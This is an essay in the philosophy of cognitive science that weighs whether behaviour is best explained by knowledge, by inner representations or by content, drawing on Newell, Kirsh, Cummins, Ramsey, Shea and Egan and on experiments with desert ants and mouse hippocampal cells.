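The story is good evidence that the knowledge level is incomplete, but weaker evidence that representations complete it. Something in the princess decided the matter, but it could have been a surge of jealousy that represented nothing. Newell's more ordinary examples are better evidence for representations. People forget telephone numbers they have just looked up, and a student who has had a new set of axioms for ten minutes has not seen most of what follows from them. (By Newell's definition she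 knows all of it, since he accepts, as an approximation, that an agent knows everything its knowledge entails.) To predict what these people will do, we need to know what they have stored, how long it lasts and how much they can do with it in the time available. Newell observes that everyday psychology already considers such limits along with knowledge and goals, and that this often predicts behaviour better than knowledge and goals alone.

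### Representation as knowledge plus access

Newell sums up his position in a slogan:

> Representation = Knowledge + Access

Access is the process of retrieving what a machine has stored, in a form it can use to choose actions. Some items take more time and effort to access than others, so each representation has a profile of these demands.

For example, suppose a machine stores a telephone directory of 1,048,576 entries, each a name with a number, sorted by name. To find a given person's number, it compares her name with the one in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain her name, and repeats this with the remaining half. Halving the list 20 times leaves one entry, so about 20 comparisons are enough. But to find the name that goes with a given number, the machine has to go through the entries one by one, because they aren't sorted by number. On average it will check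 about 524,000 of them.

If a programmer re-sorts the same entries by number, the slow lookups become fast and the fast ones slow. Other arrangements are possible. The table applies to entries stored side by side in memory, where inserting one in the middle means moving all those after it.

| Order of the entries | Finding a number from a name | Finding a name from a number | Entries moved to add a subscriber |
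|---|---|---|---|
| By name | About 20 comparisons | About 524,000 | About 524,000 |
| By number | About 524,000 | About 20 | About 524,000 |
| As they arrived | About 524,000 | About 524,000 | None |
| Two copies, one in each order | About 20 | About 20 | About 1,049,000 |

All four machines store the same facts, so they are the same at the knowledge level, but they behave differently. At a thousand comparisons a second, the machine sorted by name takes a fiftieth of a second to find a person's number, but usually several minutes to find whose number it is. If a caller hangs up after one second, only two of the four machines can reliably identify the caller in that time. Young and West make the general point that if someone knows the answer to a question, we can predict that she will be able to give it, but how long she takes depends on the details of representation and retrieval.

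Someone could always say that one of the two walkers on their way to the station knew more than the other. Here a programmer keeps the facts the same, changes only the vehicle and gets different behaviour. A defender of the argument from prediction might answer that the machine whose entries are sorted by name doesn't know whose number it is, since it can't find the owner in time. But in one second that machine can search the first thousand entries. So the defender has to say that it knows the owner of a number if and only if the owner is among the first thousand subscribers in the alphabet. With two seconds it would know the first two thousand. Nobody could work this out without looking at the order of the entries and the way the machine searches them. The defender has therefore included the representation in the account of what the machine knows, rather than shown that it is redundant.

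Access matters in reasoning as well as in looking things up. Newell discusses whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Someone who pictures the possible arrangements has far too many to check. But every domino covers one black square and one white, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Anyone who represents the problem by counting colours sees at once that the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell complains that such puzzles tempted his colleagues to treat representation as the seat of intelligence, as if a little person lived in it. His slogan doesn't explain how someone finds the good representation in the first place.

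The slogan also leaves open which processes count as access. According to Newell, when designers say that a table holds some knowledge, they mean that a suitable process for extracting it exists, even if nobody has found it yet or it would be too slow to use. When they say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that the processes now in the program could never produce the right move from the data now in it. By the first, looser standard, Flint's orbiting rock would hold a great deal of knowledge. The stricter standard excludes the rock and fits Newell's claim that representations include processes. By that standard, a directory file with no search program attached does not realise knowledge of anyone's number.

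### Knowledge without inner sentences

Newell's argument supports something weaker than Fodor's theory. It requires structures and processes, but not an inner sentence for each thing the agent knows. Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, argues that such sentences are unnecessary even if knowledge is real. He argues against the claim that every belief has an inner counterpart with the same structure as the fact believed.

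One of his examples is a rat that runs straight to the food in a maze. It behaves as if it knew that shorter paths take less time, but it could do this by following a procedure for avoiding dead ends, without representing the relation between distance and time. Another example is a program that stacks toy blocks. Its designer has arranged the steps so that it never tries to put one block where another already is. Nothing in its memory or rules means "two blocks cannot be in the same place", yet the program depends on this fact at every step.

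Kirsh accepts that such an agent, lacking a representation of the regularity, can't reason or ask questions about it. He still thinks the knowledge may be a real state of the agent. For an agent to have knowledge, he writes, "it is sufficient that processes unfold in the appropriate manner", whether or not those processes resemble a conventional computer's. But he reserves knowledge for systems complex enough to think about particular things and their properties. This would exclude an amoeba and, presumably, a cellar pump, even if they behave sensibly.

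Kirsh uses the chessboard with missing corners to explain how knowledge could constrain a mechanism without matching any part of it. The unequal numbers of black and white squares make it impossible to cover the board with dominoes, though the count is not a step in laying any domino. Knowledge might similarly limit what goes on in a brain. Kirsh admits that this comparison and two others, from chemistry and embryology, are "so schematic as to be virtually worthless for empirical research". So the thesis gives good reasons to doubt that knowledge needs inner sentences, but only a sketch of what would replace them.

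Gilbert Ryle argued that not all intelligent behaviour can come from stored rules. A rule is useless to someone who doesn't know how to apply it, and if applying it took a further rule, that rule would need another, and so on for ever. At some point, a system must do the right thing because of the way it is built. As Kirsh says, this proves that people can't store a rule for everything they do, though they may still store some.

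In later work, Kirsh proposed that information is more explicit the less computation a creature needs to extract it. The numeral "5" represents the number five more explicitly than the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" does, unless the reader has memorised the powers of five. By this measure, a directory sorted by name contains everyone's number explicitly but the owner of a given number only implicitly, even though each number is right next to its owner's name. *Explicitness with psychological ground* discusses this conflict between what it calls, after Kirsh, the structural and the process view, and proposes a compromise that keeps a requirement about structure but lets explicitness come in degrees. For explaining behaviour, the amount of computation needed is the more useful measure, because it predicts which questions a machine will answer in time.

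### Information a system uses but does not represent

Dennett's chess program, which tends to bring its queen out early, raises the same issue as the block-stacker. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks where such information could be if no part of the system has it as its content.

Sometimes knowledge is realised in the order of a system's operations. A program that finds faults in circuits might test the capacitors only after the power supply has passed its own test. When the program tests the capacitors, it relies on the power supply working, though it never stores the statement "the power supply is working".

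Sometimes what realises knowledge is partly in the surroundings. Cummins could direct you from your house to his by telling you when to turn left or right and how many houses to count. If the directions are wrong and you end up at the bus depot, you can fairly complain that he misinformed you about where he lives. Yet no line of the directions gives the location of his house. If he also gave you similar directions to Paul's house, you would have to follow both sets or trace them on a map to tell whether he and Paul lived together.

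Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. When a lamp won't light, most people remember that lamps need to be plugged in, and infer that they should check the plug. An experienced repairer just checks it. A programmer could build a repair machine that does the same, by making "if it won't start, check the plug" one of the instructions it carries out. The machine would follow the rule, but in Cummins's view it would no more represent the rule than a rubber band represents the rule that it should stretch when pulled. The text of the program may well be on the machine's disk, but it serves the software that runs the program. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* similarly distinguishes a representation *in* a system from a representation *for* it.

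Cummins concludes that none of this inexplicit information is knowledge or belief. To count as either, a representation must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. Suppose we discover that the meter the fault-finder used on the power supply was broken. A program that had stored "the power supply is working", along with the reason, could withdraw that claim and everything inferred from it. The fault-finder in Cummins's example never stored the claim, so it has nothing to withdraw and continues testing capacitors.

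Kirsh and Cummins agree about the mechanisms but disagree about what to call them. Kirsh sees some justification for saying that the block-stacker believes blocks are solid, whereas on Cummins's account it only acts in ways that suit solid blocks. Kirsh's own test for whether a state is real, that it should show itself in several independent ways, supports Cummins here. If the block-stacker never collides with a block but would accept a report that two blocks were in the same place, its grasp of solidity shows itself in only one way. (Kirsh argues that the unconscious knowledge behind speech and vision passes a restricted version of the test.) But Cummins's stricter use of "knowledge" makes it harder to explain behaviour by what agents know, because by his reckoning much of what drives an intelligent system is information that it doesn't know. He complains that cognitive scientists have neglected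 this information because of their fixation on what systems represent.

### Knowing that as a kind of knowing how

The philosopher Stephen Hetherington proposes that knowing that something is so is a kind of knowing how. On his view, to know that the station is north of the river is to be able to represent this accurately, by saying it, drawing it, answering questions about it or reasoning from it. Someone produces these representations when she uses her knowledge, and she need not have had any of them in her head beforehand. This reverses the usual picture, on which she first has a representation and can then do things with it.

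This proposal suits knowledge that people generate on demand. A schoolchild who has never multiplied 384,384 by 20,201 has no stored answer but can produce one. Fodor set aside the belief about elephants on Jupiter, but Hetherington does not have to, because almost anyone can produce the representation when asked. The proposal can also deal with the man who read the time from a stopped clock. He represented the time accurately once, but he would have given the same answer an hour later, so he was not exercising an ability to get the time right.

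It is less clear what counts as having the ability. The machine sorted by name can find whose number it is in nine minutes, and duck_master could have done the multiplication with a pencil. We can't say who knows what unless we say how much time and help to allow. Newell has to set the same limits when he specifies access. Jason Stanley and Williamson also argued in 2001 that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. On their view, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding one, that it is a way for you to ride. If they are right, explaining knowing-that as knowing-how is circular.

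Even if Hetherington is right, the proposal doesn't make vehicles redundant, because an ability needs something to sustain it. Nor does it eliminate content, because the products of an ability to represent something *accurately* have content. It only allows that whatever produces them might have none.

### A state with content or a suitable mechanism?

Whether a mechanism without content could realise knowledge depends partly on what there is to know. A designer can build unchanging facts, such as the solidity of blocks or the product of two numbers, into the way a machine works, and no part of the machine has to vary with them. But telephone numbers could easily have been different. Suppose a machine gives the right numbers for two subscribers without using any outside information. If the subscribers swap numbers and the machine still does this, its inner state must have changed, because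 in the same state it would give the same answers as before.

If the telephone company assigns each of its 1,048,576 subscribers a seven-digit number at random, there are ten million possibilities for each subscriber. A machine that can answer correctly whatever the company decides needs at least 24 million bits of memory, or about three megabytes. The rules of multiplication reduced the memory needed for 810 billion products, but random numbers follow no rule, so no procedure can reduce the memory needed here. The same holds for where a block is now, who is President and what is behind a door. An agent that can get such facts right from memory, whichever way they turn out, must have inner states that differ when the facts differ.

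This argument establishes that there are vehicles, though they need not look like a list. The three megabytes could be spread through a network in which no part belongs to any one subscriber. But the argument doesn't show that the vehicles have content. A tree's rings also vary with its age, and the pump's bit varied with the water. A description of how the directory machine compares letters and puts out digits can account for every answer it gives without mentioning telephones. If a subscriber moves away, the machine will keep giving her old number, and people will naturally say that its entry is now wrong, but they would say the same of a printed directory. Newell acknowledges that the knowledge level assumes an agent's states are about the outside world, and he leaves the explanation to the symbol level and the levels below it.

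## Error and what an inner state must do to count as a representation

A directory machine that keeps giving out a departed subscriber's old number is wrong in a perfectly orderly way, and people's mistakes are orderly too. Suppose a visitor believes that the station is south of the river when it is really north. She crosses the bridge heading south, asks passers-by for the ticket hall and allows ten minutes for the walk. Mistakes like hers are the basis of an argument for inner representations:

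1. The visitor sets off exactly as she would if the station really were to the south and she knew it.
2. Knowing is a relation to a fact, and here there is no such fact for her to be related to.
3. So knowledge that the station is to the south can't explain her walk.
4. Her mistaken walk matches the walk she would take with knowledge so closely that the same thing probably explains both.
5. So the explanation is something she would have either way: an inner state that represents the station as being to the south, whether or not it is.

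A relationalist, who explains behaviour by how subjects are related to facts, will reject the fourth step. On this view, error is failed knowledge, and a failure need not share an ingredient with a success. Similarly, we understand what a forged banknote is only by reference to genuine ones, but a genuine note is not a forged note with something added. The philosopher John McDowell defends a similar view of perception. He denies that seeing that it is raining consists of an impression of rain, which someone could also have in dry weather, plus something else. This approach also fits Williamson's view that to believe something is to treat it as if one knew it.

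The comparison also shows what is wrong with the reply. A shopkeeper accepts a forged note for the same reason he accepts a genuine one, because they look alike. Even if we have to define error in terms of knowledge, a common factor could still produce the behaviour in both cases. Failing to know where the station is also doesn't explain which way our visitor walks, since someone who thinks it is to the east fails to know too, but walks a different way. The relationalist can be more specific and say that our visitor treats "the station is to the south" as if she knew it, but then something about her has to explain why she treats that falsehood, and not another, in this way.

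A better reply appeals to what the mistaken person does know. Perhaps the visitor studied an old map, made when the station stood south of the river, and the station has since moved. Her walk then comes from knowledge of the map, or of where the station used to be. Many everyday errors are like this. The relevant knowledge is harder to find when someone seems to remember an event that never happened.

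Even if the argument from error succeeds against the relationalist, its last step, from a shared inner state to a state with content, is unjustified. A pump with a cut wire in a dry cellar can be in the same inner state as an intact pump in a wet one, but that doesn't give the state content. A forged banknote likewise shares its look with a genuine one, and that look isn't about anything. The inner state of the pump with the cut wire is an error only if it is more than a switch in the wrong position.

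### Ramsey's job description challenge

As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, William Ramsey asked researchers developing connectionist models how the simple connected units in these networks served as representations. He recalls in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that they often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" He came to think that many theories in neuroscience and connectionism call states representations without giving them anything representational to do.

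The opening chapter of Ramsey's book, *Demands on a representational theory*, sets what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a physical system contains a representation should explain how the state functions as one in that system. If a biologist claims to have found a pump in some organ but says that it only absorbs a chemical, he has found a sponge. Similarly, a theorist might call viruses representations and then explain diseases very well, but the explanations would rely only on the viruses' ordinary role as infectious agents. Ramsey therefore asks whether a state explains anything *as* a representation.

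Explaining where a state's content comes from doesn't show what makes the state serve as a representation. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on the Earth's magnetism. Someone could understand this without knowing that people use the needle to find their way, and that use is what makes the compass serve as a representation. But a compass needs a person to read it. A theory of mind that puts a reader inside the head has to explain how the reader understands what it reads, which is the kind of ability the theory was supposed to explain.

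A theory can avoid positing an inner reader by weakening the conditions for being a representation, but those conditions may then be too weak. Newell proposed that X designates Y relative to a process if the process's behavior, given X as input, depends on Y. Ramsey points out that how he digests a beer depends on what he has already eaten, yet the beer does not designate that food. Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience, which would include a scar. Ramsey objects that with definitions this broad, it is hard to imagine a theory without representations, and the claim that minds use them is no longer interesting.

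Ramsey mainly argues against the idea that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. For example, neuroscientists often say that a cell represents edges because it fires when an edge appears and passes its activity on. Ramsey thinks such a cell is better described as a relay. In his book, he contrasts two driverless cars on an S-shaped road. One has rods on its sides, and when something pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns away from that side. The other has a rudder that moves along a groove, and its front wheels point the same way as the rudder. If the groove has the same shape as the road, this car can take the bends without touching anything.

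The rod works because things push it, and saying that it stands for a wall adds nothing to the explanation. The groove works because its shape matches the road's. If we put the grooved car on a road that bends the other way, it will follow the old road's bends and crash, and we can predict where from the groove's shape. So the groove can misrepresent the road in a definite way.

Dretske would reply that a rod can be wrong too. If learning or evolution had connected the rod to the steering because it indicated walls, indicating walls would be its function, and it would fail whenever a bird pushed it. Ramsey thinks Dretske was right to ask how a state's meaning could be relevant to its effects, but that Dretske's answer reduces representation to conditions that aren't representational. They disagree about whether the rod's job looks like representing. Ramsey admits that applying his test requires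 judgement, and people who already think of the pump's bit as a crude gauge will judge differently.

### Representing correctly as an explanation of success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) bases a theory of content on what representations are supposed to explain. He holds that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. People with delusions, for instance, run into trouble partly because they represent the world so inaccurately.

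Shea first has to say which outcomes count as successes. By his definitions, which Egan quotes in a review of his book, an output is a "task function" of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Second, either somebody designed the system to produce it, or producing it has become established because it helped such systems to evolve, this system to learn, or this organism to survive. Stabbing someone can count as a success, since the definition doesn't require the outcome to be good.

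A system uses representations to perform a task function if it calculates with internal states that stand in useful relations to its surroundings. The relation may be a correlation, or a match between the structure of the states and the structure of what they concern. Whichever relation explains how the system performs its task determines what a state represents. The pump illustrates this, though it may do too little calculating to qualify. Its bit correlates with both the voltage in the sensor wire and the water, but the correlation with water explains why cellars end up dry, so the bit represents water. When the bit is 1 in a dry cellar, it misrepresents the cellar, which explains why the pump runs needlessly.

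This bears on the argument from duplicates, where the internalist explained the removal of water by two separate facts, that the bit was 1 and that the cellar was wet. On Shea's theory, a bit that is 1 in a wet cellar represents the cellar correctly, so the internalist's explanation already cites correct representation under another description. The internalist can rightly reply that the prediction works just as well for someone who has never thought of the bit as being about anything. But that person's only reason to pair the bit with the water and not with the lamp is that the pair predicts well. For Shea, the reason to pair them is that the designer relied on the bit's correlation with water.

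The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects that Shea's theory finds representations in systems too simple to have them. For Krakauer, a system has representations only if it has something like a model that it can use offline, when it is not just responding to its current input. In a published reply to his critics, Shea writes that "representations are not posited, they are discovered," and argues that Krakauer confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what it is to have them. He compares this to general relativity, which we need to explain Mercury's orbit but not the flight of a cannonball, even though the structures it describes are present on Earth too.

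Shea doesn't attribute representations to every system that behaves sensibly. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its body. If it does this with a collection of direct links from skin to limb, he says, it has no representations, even though it gets the same result as an animal that has them. But he allows that some simple systems do have representations even though their behaviour can be explained without mentioning content. Egan raises a stronger version of this worry, that content explains nothing at all on his theory, and Shea has replied to her separately.

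On Shea's account, task functions usually depend on history, so a newly assembled copy of Dretske's jay has none yet and represents nothing, though it would avoid the same butterflies. Shea also accepts this result, which Stich would welcome. Shea can reply that nothing the copy does counts as succeeding or failing until learning or survival has begun to shape its behaviour. But then content helps to explain behaviour only when we describe the behaviour as a success or a failure.

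### Inner models

Ramsey's own answer to his challenge resembles the grooved car. He thinks classical computational theories of mind give representations a real job, because they hold that the brain solves problems by running a model whose elements stand in for parts of what it models. Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, traces this idea to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist of the 1940s. In Williams's version, the brain makes predictions using models that copy the network of causes and probabilities in the body and the world. If someone's abilities depend on good predictions, and good predictions depend on accurate models, then the accuracy of her models helps explain what she can do.

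The similarity lies in relations, since a model in the brain need not look like anything. Suppose inner states v1, v2, v3 and so on stand for places x1, x2, x3 and so on. They share a structure with the places if there is a relation R between states and a relation S between places such that, for any two of them,

> vi stands in R to vj if and only if xi stands in S to xj.

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. S might be nearness between places, and R might be a tendency of cells to fire together, provided that only cells for neighbouring places do this.

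Matches of this kind are easy to find. Four coins in a row match four towns along a railway line, since adjacent coins correspond to adjacent towns, but the coins represent nothing. Similarity is also mutual, yet a road does not represent the groove in a car. Shea therefore requires that the system use the relation between the states. A fuel gauge's needle is higher when the tank is fuller, but nothing in the car uses the relations between needle positions, so Shea counts the gauge as an organised system of signs, not a structural representation.

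The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pressed him on whether the rat meets this requirement. Place cells sometimes fire in sequence while the rat is resting or pausing, as if it were running a route, and many researchers regard this as evidence of a map. Camp described three systems that could produce much the same recordings:

- One keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has travelled. Cells that fired together helped to add entries to the list, but the rat finds its way by using the list.
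- Another runs through chains of cells when it compares routes, and uses the time from cell to cell as a measure of distance.
- In the last, activity spreads through the whole network, so that each place has its position relative to all the others at once.

Shea agrees that the chains are a structural representation of nearness and the list is not, and that only the spreading network should be called a map. He also concedes to Krakauer that researchers have not conclusively shown that these sequences guide the rat.

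Models make it easier to see how content could explain something. The grooved car gets round the bend because its groove has the shape of the road, and a model is accurate when it has the right shape. The explanation depends on the match between the two shapes, even though an internalist can list them as separate facts. But similarity alone cannot settle which thing a model is about, as the two towns with identical street plans showed. Williams's answer is use, as with paper maps, since a model is a tool that serves somebody's goals in dealing with a particular thing. Sceptics such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin can accept both the match and the use and still deny that together they amount to content.

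### Ants on stilts

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander in search of food and then run straight home, often without landmarks. To do this, an ant has to keep track of direction and distance. In 2006, biologists from Ulm and Zürich reported a test of whether ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder along a channel with a featureless floor. They then caught the ants at the feeder, altered their legs, gave them food to carry and put them in a parallel channel with no nest in it. An ant starts running back and forth in search of the entrance once it has gone as far as it expects to, and the biologists recorded where this happened.

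The biologists glued pig-bristle stilts to some ants' legs and cut other ants' legs short. A third group kept its normal legs, and each group had 25 ants. The biologists tested the altered ants again on a later day, after the ants had been back in the nest and had walked out to the feeder on their new legs.

The biologists could not count steps during the runs, but they filmed other ants and found that the average stride was 13.0 millimetres on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. The table uses these averages to estimate how far the ants in each group would walk if they took as many strides home as they had on the way out.

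| Legs on the way out | Legs on the way home | Estimated strides out | Same number of strides home | Where the ants searched (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 770 | 10.0 m | 10.20 m |
| Normal | Stilts | 770 | 11.4 m | 15.30 m |
| Normal | Stumps | 770 | 6.6 m | 5.75 m |
| Stilts | Stilts | 680 | 10.0 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | Stumps | 1,160 | 10.0 m | 10.25 m |

The ants erred in the predicted direction each time and stopped erring once they had made both journeys on the same legs. They can't have been timing themselves, because ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ones and still went about five metres further. The size of that overshoot is less well explained. The biologists raised their prediction to 14.25 metres by assuming that ants on stilts would run at 0.48 metres a second and so take longer strides, but they averaged only 0.29.

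The result must have an inner cause, because ants that stopped after 6 metres and ants that ran on for 15 had all walked the same 10 metres out, and nothing in the test channel marked where the nest should have been. Each ant must have carried some state from the outward journey that its strides home then used up. From this description, we can predict where the ants will search without mentioning what the state is about.

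A relationalist can accept it too, by saying that the ant has an accurate record of its outward strides and goes wrong only because somebody has changed its legs. Someone who believes in content will say that the ant misrepresents the distance home. On both accounts the ant ends up in the same place. *The desert ant odometer* (2007), a follow-up study, favours the second account, since it found that the mechanism does more than count strides and also takes account of stride length and walking speed. Shea's theory favours it as well, because getting home depends on covering the right distance, however many strides that takes.

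Content becomes useful when we ask which ants will find their nest. Ants that walk on normal legs both ways start home with a total of about 770 strides, and ants that walk on stumps both ways start with about 1,160, yet both would reach the nest. Ants that set out on normal legs and return on stilts have the same total as the normal ants but miss the nest. The successful ants share a state that corresponds to the real distance, given the legs they are walking on. An internalist can list the state, the legs and the distance separately, but will need a different list for each leg length.

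### Fear of a harmless box

The ants' errors came from a journey that took place. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, gave mice a fear that corresponded to no event. They used genetically engineered mice and a virus to make neurons that were active during a chosen period sensitive to light. A drug in the food prevented neurons from becoming light-sensitive, so the researchers could start and end the period by changing the diet. They worked mainly on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.

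Mice first explored box A off the drug, so the cells active there became sensitive to light. The next day, back on the drug, they received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light through an optical fibre reactivated the box A cells. When the researchers returned them to A, where nothing bad had happened to them, they froze, a sign of fear, significantly more than they had before the shocks. In a third box, C, they froze no more than usual. The experiment used eight mice, and six others without the light-sensitive protein went through the same procedure and did not develop the fear.

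In a second version, the mice visited both A and C before the shocks, but the light reactivated only the cells labelled for A. The 11 mice in the main group again froze in A but not in C. Twelve mice without the protein and nine that had the protein but got no light did not show this pattern. When the researchers labelled the cells for C instead, the mice came to fear C and not A. Another group of eight mice avoided whichever of two chambers had its labelled cells reactivated during the shocks. More recently, *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reported the same effect with cells labelled when the mice were 17 days old and reactivated during shocks at 63 days.

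The relationalist's best reply to the argument from error does not work well here. The mouse had been in A and had been shocked, but it had no experience of being shocked in A that could explain its fear. Light falling on particular cells linked the box to the shock. Nobody can explain why the mouse fears A and not C without mentioning those cells, so this experiment is excellent evidence that vehicles matter.

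The experiment is weaker evidence for content. The shocks could have strengthened the connections from whichever cells were active to cells that produce fear, so that the mouse froze when box A later activated many of the same cells. This would explain the freezing without assuming that the cells represent the box. It would also explain why the mice developed no false fear when Ramirez and colleagues tried the procedure in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The overlap between the cells activated by boxes A and C was about 1% in the dentate gyrus but 30% in CA1. The researchers suggest that CA1 may distinguish places more by the timing of activity than by which cells are active.

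The account does need one fact about the world, namely that box A activates these cells and box C mostly doesn't. Without it, we could predict that the mouse would freeze when the cells fired, but not where. Ramsey would say that this fact makes the cells receptors for box A. One reason to count them as representations is that they stood in for A during the shocks, when the mouse was somewhere else. A relay can't do much when its usual cause is absent unless something else sets it off, but here the experimenters' light set the cells off, so a relay could have done the same. Mice that recall one place while in another, without the light, would be better evidence.

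It is also unclear what the false content would be. A mouse might freeze because it remembers being shocked in A, because it expects to be shocked there now, or because the box simply frightens it. Only the first is a false memory in the ordinary sense, but freezing looks the same in all three cases. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles* adds that nobody has established whether cells carry the same memory content when reactivated artificially as they do in natural recall.

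### Running past the reward

Ramirez and colleagues selected cells by the box in which the cells were active, whereas Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, selected them by where they were active within a single space. Their mice ran on a wheel with their heads held still, while a projection around them showed a two-metre track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a zone between about 160 and 179 centimetres along the track, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the end wall. Before any stimulation, the mice got 61% of their trials right.

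The researchers recorded about 600 neurons in CA1 in each session, of which about 140 were place cells. They then used laser light to activate chosen cells for one second whenever the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark. In some sessions they targeted cells that normally fire in the reward zone, in others cells that normally fire near the start, and in others cells with no preferred place. On average, only about 15 of the targeted reward-zone cells responded.

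Activating those reward-zone cells made the mice lick more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward. Across 12 sessions with eight mice, licking increased more when more of the targeted cells responded. Activating cells with no preferred place had no such effect, even though more cells responded, so the effect depended on which cells fired and not just on how many. But the reward-zone cells are usually active when a mouse is licking, so activating them may simply have triggered the habit. The researchers also estimate that one or two of them may have been cells that respond to reward and not to place. An inner cause is therefore enough to explain the extra licking.

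Stimulating the cells for the start of the track made the mice run past the reward zone more often, half a metre later and after the stimulation had ended. During the stimulation, the mice did not lick more and their average speed did not change significantly, whereas cells that merely triggered running would have had their effect straight away. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the stimulation set back an internal measure of how far the mouse had come. If so, the mice, like the ants on stilts, went too far because an inner state did not match the distance they had covered.

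Stimulating place cells also suppressed other place cells, so the mice might have missed the reward zone because they were confused, not because they took themselves to be further back. Confusion alone doesn't explain why stimulating the reward-zone cells had the opposite effect and reduced the time that mice spent beyond the zone. But each comparison used seven mice, and the researchers think that the mice relied on an internal measure only in some trials.

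The researchers chose cells by where they normally fired, and from this they could tell roughly how the mice would go wrong. Someone who knew every connection in the mouse's brain could presumably predict the overshoot without that information, but the researchers had no such knowledge. The experiment therefore supports explaining behaviour by what place cells correlate with, and gives some support to the idea that the cells help to keep track of position. It doesn't test whether relations between the cells represent relations between places, because the stimulation changed which cells were active and was not designed to alter the links between them. To test that, someone would have to link the cells for two distant places and see whether the animal then looked for a short cut.

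## Treating content as a gloss on the mechanism

The philosopher William Bechtel thinks that research on place cells, like that of Robinson and colleagues, aims to find out what the cells represent. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, disagrees. She thinks researchers have done the important work once they know which outside conditions a cell responds to and how its firing affects later behaviour. On her view, saying that the cell "represents" the start of the track is then a convenient way to describe the result.

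Deflationism about content holds that inner vehicles are real and explanatory, but that theorists assign their content for their own purposes. Egan presents her current version in a 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, and sums it up in three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. A state can count as a representation without standing in any special relation to what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. People always attribute content for some practical purpose.

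### Moving an edge detector

Egan's favourite example is the first stage of vision in David Marr's theory of 1982. Light gives each point of the retinal image a brightness. A filter smooths these values by averaging each with its neighbours, using weights that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian. It then applies the Laplacian, which measures how the slope of the brightness is changing:

> output = ∇²(G ∗ I)

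Here I is the image, G is the bell curve, ∗ is the averaging and ∇² is the Laplacian. The table shows a simplified version for a single row of points. Smoothing gives each point half its own brightness plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Each point's output is the sum of its two neighbours' smoothed values minus twice its own.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
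| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes sign between points 4 and 5, where dark meets light. A place where the sign changes is called a zero-crossing. On Earth, if zero-crossings appear in the same place whether the filter smooths a little or a lot, there is probably a real boundary there, such as the edge of an object.

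In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) imagines the filter in a world where light behaves differently, or in a brain kept alive in a vat. Given the same numbers, it would produce the same output by the same steps. It would also do so in an auditory system, smoothing a signal from sound. But the computation would no longer help anyone to see, so a theorist would no longer take its output to represent the same thing.

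Egan accordingly divides an account of vision into a "theory proper" and a gloss. The theory proper covers the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and the structures that carry out those steps. It also has an "ecological component", meaning facts about the normal surroundings, such as what zero-crossings usually line up with. The gloss is an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain. The statement that a state represents an edge belongs to the gloss, and so does misrepresentation. In dim light, a shadow may produce the state that edges usually produce. The filter has still computed its function correctly, and we call the result a mistake because we are explaining how people find edges.

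According to Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), Marr's own choices fit this picture fairly well. Marr said a structure represented something in the outside world if it usually occurred with something he could easily describe, even a varied set such as "a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance". Individual zero-crossings don't reliably occur with anything so easy to describe, so he said they represented discontinuities in the image.

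Egan makes the same point with a story about a visual device that tracks edges on Earth. Its exact duplicate on Twin Earth tracks shadows, which helps creatures there to see. The author of a textbook on the device rewrites it for both planets and says that the device represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Each edition now needs an appendix explaining how edgedows relate to what local readers care about, and sales on Earth fall. "Edge" was the better word for readers on Earth, though the device hadn't changed. But it would have been wrong on Twin Earth whatever readers there preferred, because the device doesn't track edges there.

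### Beliefs and thermometers

Egan's 2025 book extends deflationism to everyday beliefs. She compares attributing a belief to taking a measurement, as Orlandi (2026) explains in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*. "It is 20°C" uses a number to pick out a temperature, but there is no number in the air. "She believes that it is raining" likewise uses a sentence to pick out a set of causes in a person, so that we can predict what she will do. Fodor's biconditional required an inner representation that means it is raining. Egan thinks our ordinary talk about beliefs doesn't commit us to one.

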